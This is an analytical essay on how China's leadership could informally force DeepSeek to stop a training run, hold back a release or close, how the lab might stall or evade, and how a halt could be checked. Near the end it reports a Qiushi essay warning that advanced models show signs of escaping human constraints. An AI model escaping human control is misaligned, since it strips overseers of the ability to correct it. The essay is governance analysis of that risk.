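Suppose China's leaders learn on a Monday that DeepSeek is training a model they consider dangerous. They want DeepSeek to end the run by Friday and publish nothing, and they don't want to put the order in writing. There is no publicly known case of Chinese officials telling a laboratory to end a training run, but the way they dealt with Ant, Didi, Manus and Nvidia's chips suggests how such an order would reach DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and what would happen if he refused.

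### From the leadership to the engineers

Xi Jinping would probably make the decision to stop DeepSeek himself, as he reportedly did with Ant's share offering. An agency could act without him, but its order would have less authority. Liang has met Xi and the premier and could try to find out whether they agreed with the order.

The CAC would be the most natural body to deliver the order. As the office of a Party commission, it can pass on the leaders' decision without drafting anything, and as a state agency it can open a formal review if Liang does not comply. It might need technical help to discuss a training run, because its specialised teams, according to the Carnegie Endowment, have mostly audited how models answer politically sensitive questions.

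Zhejiang's leaders are another possible channel, since they already involve themselves in DeepSeek's affairs. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they screen its investors and have reportedly told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. But DeepSeek's main operations are probably in Beijing, and the province has its own reasons to want the company to grow. Going through Zhejiang would also be slower and less secret, so the leadership would more likely have the CAC summon Liang to a meeting in the capital on Tuesday.

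The officials at that meeting would have to specify which work had to stop, because training continues after pre-training. In later stages, such as reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and a program scores the results, which can make it much better at programming or mathematics. If the officials mentioned only the pre-training run, DeepSeek's engineers could take the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model, and carry on with the later stages. The model would keep improving even though Liang had done what the officials asked.

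A pause of a few days would do Liang little harm, because engineers can restart a training run from its last checkpoint. Leaving the chips idle would not be very expensive either. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* estimates that DeepSeek needed 2,000 to 2,500 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for two to three months to train V4-Pro, which it released in April 2026. At the report's price of roughly $70,000 per chip, that is at most $175 million of equipment. If the chips last four years, leaving them idle for a month wastes less than $4 million, a small sum for a company that raised nearly $16 billion in October.

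A year-long halt would be much harder to accept, because rivals would overtake DeepSeek and Liang would have to give up the work he cares about most. Jiang reported that Liang repeatedly told investors in May that he remained committed to building artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. Officials might therefore do better to ask for a two-week pause and extend it than to demand an indefinite stop at the first meeting.

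Liang could delay complying without refusing. He could ask for a written order, so that he could later explain to investors why the next model was late. He could ask whether Alibaba and Moonshot had received the same instruction. He could also agree in the meeting and then call the NDRC, which has more interest in AI growth than the CAC has, to ask for the decision to be softened. If the run had only three weeks left, a month of discussion would give him time to finish the model.

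If he refused outright, officials could quickly retaliate by rejecting his staff's travel requests and DeepSeek's applications for H200 chips. They could also block the company's planned stock market listing in Shanghai. 郑 reports that a person familiar with the matter confirmed DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities, a state-backed investment bank, to prepare it. The exchange and the securities regulator would both have to approve the listing, and Ant's experience shows that they can reverse a decision late in the process.

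The next step would be a cybersecurity review, during which the CAC could require DeepSeek to suspend the run as a precaution. Officials could then enter the company's offices, as they did at Didi. By then the halt would rest on a formal legal act, though perhaps a weakly justified one, and the leaders would have lost the secrecy they wanted.

Liang would know all this on Tuesday. If he believed that the order came from Xi, he would very likely stop the run that week. An order from the CAC alone would probably also work, but he might first test whether the agency had support from above. He might also not obey, since Didi listed against the CAC's suggestion. A request from a district or city official would be the least likely to succeed. These judgments are based on a handful of cases in other fields, none of which involved a founder giving up the main purpose of the company.

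### How independent DeepSeek is

American critics of DeepSeek would expect Liang to have even less choice. In January 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the US commerce secretary about documents the committee had obtained from Nvidia. According to *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026), the documents showed that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive help with models that China's military later used.

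The Washington Examiner's *China's AI 'myth'* (2025) includes wider claims by the American Security Project, a Washington think tank. The think tank argues that state agencies, military contractors and state-owned companies rescued DeepSeek from failure with money and equipment. It identifies Inspur, which the US Defense Department classes as a Chinese military company, as DeepSeek's cloud supplier, and Sugon, which is under American sanctions, as a server supplier. It also asserts that two companies linked to the agency that supervises state-owned enterprises financed DeepSeek early on.

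Much of this is weak evidence of control. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone, including the Chinese military, can use its models without asking. Buying a server from a sanctioned company does not give the seller a say in research. The claim about early state financing would matter more, but the think tank acknowledges that the two companies do not appear in High-Flyer's shareholder reports. It interprets their absence as a sign that official disclosures obscure the state's role. That is possible, but if so, outsiders cannot check the claim.

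The critics' best argument is that DeepSeek depends on the government for so much that the government can have power over it, even if the company has no hidden owner and its founder holds nearly all the votes. Officials can decide which chips DeepSeek imports, whether its researchers may travel and whether it may list its shares. Its chatbot already follows the state's censorship rules.

Other analysts stress how late the central government got involved. The Diplomat argues that local governments, more than Beijing, incubated start-ups like DeepSeek by offering cheap land and rent, tax breaks and help with recruitment. Thousands of companies received such support, and it gave officials no particular leverage over any of them. High-Flyer financed DeepSeek for years, and the state is not known to have owned any of it until June 2026, long after its R1 model had made it famous. Most of the state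 investors that then bought in accepted non-voting shares. DeepSeek also returned to Nvidia's chips after trying, with official encouragement, to train on Huawei's.

But DeepSeek may not have much freedom, even though the state arrived late. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe what they learned at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July. Graylin writes that DeepSeek has no conventional business model and that its valuation rests partly on an expectation that the state will underwrite its success. If investors do expect this, Liang could lose much of the company's value just by falling out with the government in public.

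Analysts who stress DeepSeek's independence describe its ordinary decisions better than its critics do. There is no good evidence that officials choose its research projects or approve its budget. Yet Jack Ma also built his company with little help from Beijing, and that did not protect Ant's share offering. No dispute has become public in which DeepSeek stood to lose something valuable by obeying officials. Such a dispute would be better evidence of whether an informal order could stop the company than its ownership records are.

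### Where DeepSeek trains its models

If Liang refused or stalled, officials could try to shut down DeepSeek's computers, if they knew where the machines were. A senior American official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China. The chips were probably at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official declined to explain how the US government knew.

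An earlier report, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), describes how the chips might have arrived. Suppliers reportedly installed them in data centres in countries that permitted their sale, waited for an inspection, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. This account also relies on unnamed sources.

Technical evidence now supports the claim about the chips. Before training begins, software fills a model with random numbers, and their pattern depends partly on how the chip divides the work among its processor cores. Traces of this pattern remain in the finished weights. Unemployment Labs searched about six trillion combinations of starting numbers and layouts for ones that would reproduce these traces. DeepSeek's two V4 models matched Blackwell chips, while its V3 model of December 2024 matched an older Nvidia generation. The method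 also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. The match shows only which type of chip generated the starting numbers, but the engineers would have had little reason to train on a different type.

The fingerprint cannot show which country the chips were in. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories still do most of their frontier training on Blackwell-class hardware that they reach through partners abroad. DeepSeek may be an exception, as the American official suggested, or it may use chips both in China and abroad. If the run were in a foreign data centre, officials in Beijing could not enter the building or cut its power. They would have to make Liang or his engineers end the run remotely, or persuade the foreign operator to end it.

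If the run is in Inner Mongolia, officials' options depend on who owns the building, which is unclear. If the laboratory rents its space, officials can ask the landlord to shut down the machines, and a landlord with other tenants and licences to protect would have little reason to refuse. If the laboratory owns the site, officials would have to send people in or go to the electricity supplier.

Cutting the power would stop a training run within seconds, but it might also take DeepSeek's public service offline, and the laboratory could resume from a checkpoint when the power returned or at another site. To make the halt last, officials would have to take control of the chips or the checkpoints. Closing one data centre might only slow the work, because High-Flyer also built a cluster of 10,000 older Nvidia chips.

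The state's other physical means of pressure mostly affect the chatbot. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia for inference and has no current plan to train on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). If officials told Huawei to hold back deliveries, DeepSeek would have trouble serving more users, but a training run on Nvidia chips could continue. The state telecom firms China Mobile and China Telecom could disconnect the chatbot from the public, but this would affect a training run less because its chips mainly exchange data with each other inside the building.

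The state's physical hold on DeepSeek will probably grow, because the company wants to add one gigawatt of computing capacity in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, about 350 kilometres from Beijing. DeepSeek will build some of this capacity and rent the rest from other companies, and hopes to have at least part of it running by late 2027 or early 2028, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026). The full project would be far larger than any AI data centre a Chinese company was operating in July 2026.

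Ulanqab is a hub in a national plan to move computing to places with cheap power. More than a dozen firms have projects there, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). A laboratory that concentrates its computing in one such city depends on a few landlords, local officials and power companies. If DeepSeek also starts to train there, the leadership will have a much easier target than it has today.

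### What Beijing can see

In the hypothetical case, the leaders already know about the training run. In practice they might not, because DeepSeek doesn't have to file a model with regulators until it is ready to offer it to the public. No agency is known to require Chinese laboratories to report a training run when it starts.

Officials could learn some of this from DeepSeek's applications for H200 chips, the financial reports that the National AI Industry Investment Fund can see, and Party members on the staff. But these sources are most useful for chips that DeepSeek buys openly. If it did obtain Blackwells through smugglers, neither the chips nor their purpose would appear in an application to regulators. DeepSeek might also disguise them in its accounts, although that would be a serious risk for a company preparing to list.

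Smuggled chips would also give officials leverage over Liang. Investigating how the chips entered the country would give them a reason to search the data centre, and perhaps to bar him from leaving China. It is equally possible that some officials have known about the chips all along and ignored them, in which case they might not want an investigation.

Electricity records for the whole Ulanqab site would hardly show whether a training run had stopped. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including cooling, a run on 2,500 chips draws about five megawatts, or 0.5% of the one gigawatt planned there. Meters on individual rows of servers would be more useful, because training tends to use power around the clock, whereas a chatbot uses less when its users are asleep.

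Checking a halt at a known site is manageable. Inspectors could compare the software that assigns work to the chips with the power readings and see whether new checkpoints were appearing. They would need technical expertise, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported institution that trains large models itself, probably has the best people for this. But it competes with DeepSeek, which would object to showing it unfinished work. Triolo, writing in the same collection as Graylin, finds little public evidence that the laboratory has legal authority to demand access to other developers' models before release.

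It would be much harder to confirm that DeepSeek had not moved the run elsewhere. A team could copy a checkpoint to a rented data centre abroad and continue under another company's name. Inspectors in Inner Mongolia would find idle chips and report that the order had worked. Published or leaked weights can reveal a hidden run afterwards, as the Blackwell fingerprints did, but a laboratory that kept the finished model for its own use would leave no such evidence.

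DeepSeek would still need people to train a model secretly. Unemployment Labs puts the smallest plausible cluster for V4-Pro at 750 chips, which somebody has to rent, connect and repair. Dozens of employees might notice, and each would risk trouble with the authorities for a model that DeepSeek could not sell. That risk is probably a better safeguard than any technical check, but it deters staff only if they believe officials would eventually find out.

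### Holding back a release, withdrawing a service or closing the lab

Officials could be more confident about some of the other halts, mainly because they could see whether DeepSeek had obeyed.

| Halt | Channel most likely to work | How officials would check | Chance of success without formal legal process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a training run | Order to Liang with the leadership's backing | Inspecting data centres | High at a known site, low for a hidden run |
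| Holding back a release | Call from the CAC before publication | Watching for the model online | Very high |
| Withdrawing a running service | Order from the CAC to DeepSeek or the app stores | Trying to use the service | Very high for DeepSeek's own app |
| Closing the lab | Sustained pressure on Liang | Company register, staff and premises | Uncertain |

A release is the easiest step to stop. DeepSeek loses little by waiting another month, and the CAC can leave the filing for a new public service unfinished. Open weights need a separate instruction, because an engineer can upload them in an afternoon. Officials might get some warning from Huawei, since DeepSeek gave Huawei several weeks to work with V4 before the release. The main danger is a leak, because once a model is finished, one employee with a copy could publish it against the wishes of both Liang and the government.

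DeepSeek could switch off its own chatbot within minutes, but that would not remove its models from use. State-owned enterprises and local governments have been deploying them, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and hospitals and hotel groups use them too. Inside China, officials could order their own agencies to stop using the models and press cloud companies to remove them, but they could do nothing about copies abroad.

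The weights already online also limit what a training halt could achieve. Stopping DeepSeek's next run would prevent its next model, but other laboratories could still download V4 and train it further, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. Graylin reports that DeepSeek intends to keep publishing weights, and each new release would reduce what a later halt could achieve.

Informal pressure is least suited to closing DeepSeek. Liang has the votes to dissolve the company, but officials would be asking him to destroy his life's work and much of his fortune. 郑 notes that the Hurun rich list put that fortune at 280 billion yuan in October, the seventh largest in China. Tencent, CATL and several state-owned companies would also lose the money they invested. Investors, employees and customers would ask for an explanation, so the order could hardly stay secret. If the leadership wanted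 the laboratory gone, it would probably revoke licences or arrange a takeover by another company. A takeover would preserve the staff and the models, and might not stop the research.

### Several laboratories at once

Stopping DeepSeek alone would mostly help its competitors. If the leaders feared a kind of model rather than a company, they would have to stop all eight main developers: the five start-ups, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

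If each of the eight developers had a 90% chance of really stopping, and these chances were independent, all eight would stop only 43% of the time. At 99% each, the figure would be 92%. In reality, the chances are not independent. An order from Xi to the whole industry would be more credible than an order to one company, so each developer would be more likely to stop. But the developers could also all use the same loophole, such as computing power abroad, which would make their failures more likely to coincide.

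Some evidence suggests that they would have the means. The US government believes that Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds to train its models, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026). Moonshot reportedly got round both Chinese import controls and American export controls. A supplier was installing about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Unemployment Labs. That is more than ten times as many as DeepSeek seems to have needed for V4-Pro.

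Zhipu would be easier to stop. It has trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei chips and is building a one-gigawatt site that will use only Chinese chips. As more laboratories move to Chinese chips in Chinese data centres, the leadership will find it easier to stop them all. American export controls may delay that move, as long as the controls encourage laboratories to train abroad on hardware they cannot bring into China.

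Secrecy would become a disadvantage in a general halt, because each founder would want to know that the others had stopped, and an unwritten order could not assure them of that. A founder who suspected a rival of continuing would have a strong reason to continue too. Officials could tell all eight founders together, but dozens of people would soon know about the order. Firms would probably comply more reliably with a published rule backed by inspections, but officials would lose the deniability that makes informal orders attractive.

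The CAC, the NDRC and the science ministry have long competed for control of AI policy, which would further complicate an informal order. Agencies may already be sending different signals. In July 2026 laboratory leaders told Graylin that the government was not pressing them to keep their weights private, although officials were reportedly considering export controls on advanced models. Graylin suggests that officials had not yet told the laboratories, disagreed among themselves, or had a narrower restriction in mind.

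An explicit decision by Xi would end open disagreement about whether to halt, but the agencies would still have to work out what the decision required. The CAC might want all training above a certain size to stop. The industry and planning agencies might argue for exceptions for medicine, manufacturing or models that run on Huawei chips. Companies would then have an incentive to describe their work as fitting whichever exception survived.

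Local governments would look for exceptions too. Graylin writes that regional leaders are assessed on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. A successful AI company helps directly with the first three. The Jamestown Foundation writes that Hangzhou has supported technology firms for more than twenty years, including when Xi was Zhejiang's Party secretary. Other places want the same success. In one speech, Guangdong's Party chief mentioned industrial policy and related terms 79 times and held up DeepSeek as an example, according to The Diplomat.

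None of these officials would openly defy the central leadership, which controls their careers. They are more likely to interpret an order loosely, warn a favoured company that inspectors are coming, or welcome engineers whose old project has ended. This would hardly matter during a short halt, but over a year or two it could bring much of the work back under other names.

### Whether Beijing would want to stop

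The leadership has so far focused mostly on developing AI. Global Times reports that the NDRC cites estimates that new computing networks will attract 4 trillion yuan of direct investment between 2026 and 2030. Officials also tend to see a lack of progress as a danger in itself. The Carnegie Endowment quotes a phrase common in Party circles: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

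Chinese officials have usually used "AI safety" to mean control over information. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators still described it that way in July 2026, and he concluded that proposals based on a loss of human control over AI were unlikely to get far in Beijing. But Triolo, who attended the same conference, called Xi's remarks there on AI safety groundbreaking and thought that attention to catastrophic risks was beginning to grow. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since Graylin was describing regulators and companies, while Triolo was mainly describing researchers and Xi.

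An essay published in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, favours Triolo's reading. The essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

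That month Xi and Donald Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen. In its account of the talks, China called for the two countries to keep AI under human control at all times. Trump spoke of joint guardrails but gave no details. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

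The *Qiushi* essay is good evidence that senior people now consider loss of control a respectable worry, but much weaker evidence that they would give up a leading model because of it. An essay doesn't commit any agency to anything, and *Qiushi* has also published articles that treat open-source AI as central to China's strength. And a promise to keep humans in control doesn't require anyone to stop training. Officials could say they had kept the promise by testing models more carefully or by keeping people in charge of weapons.

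Some of the diplomatic wording may be meant mainly for foreign audiences, since Beijing gains from looking responsible while it negotiates over chips and from warning that American laboratories are racing ahead. This explanation fits *Qiushi* less well, because the journal's main readers are Party officials, who look to it for guidance on what the leadership thinks.

The leaders would be most reluctant to stop a training run on their own initiative while American laboratories continued. They would lose ground at once, and a foreign model could still cause the harm they were trying to prevent. They would have much less to lose by holding back a single release, for example if tests showed that the model could hack into banks or power stations. Since DeepSeek publishes its weights, Chinese companies and agencies would be among the first targets of anyone who misused the model.

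A serious accident in China that officials traced to a Chinese model could make the leadership willing to stop the training itself, especially if the developer had a larger version in progress. An agreement under which American laboratories also paused could have the same effect. Beijing would then want to convince Washington that Chinese laboratories had stopped, but American negotiators would be unlikely to accept its word that it had privately told founders to stop.
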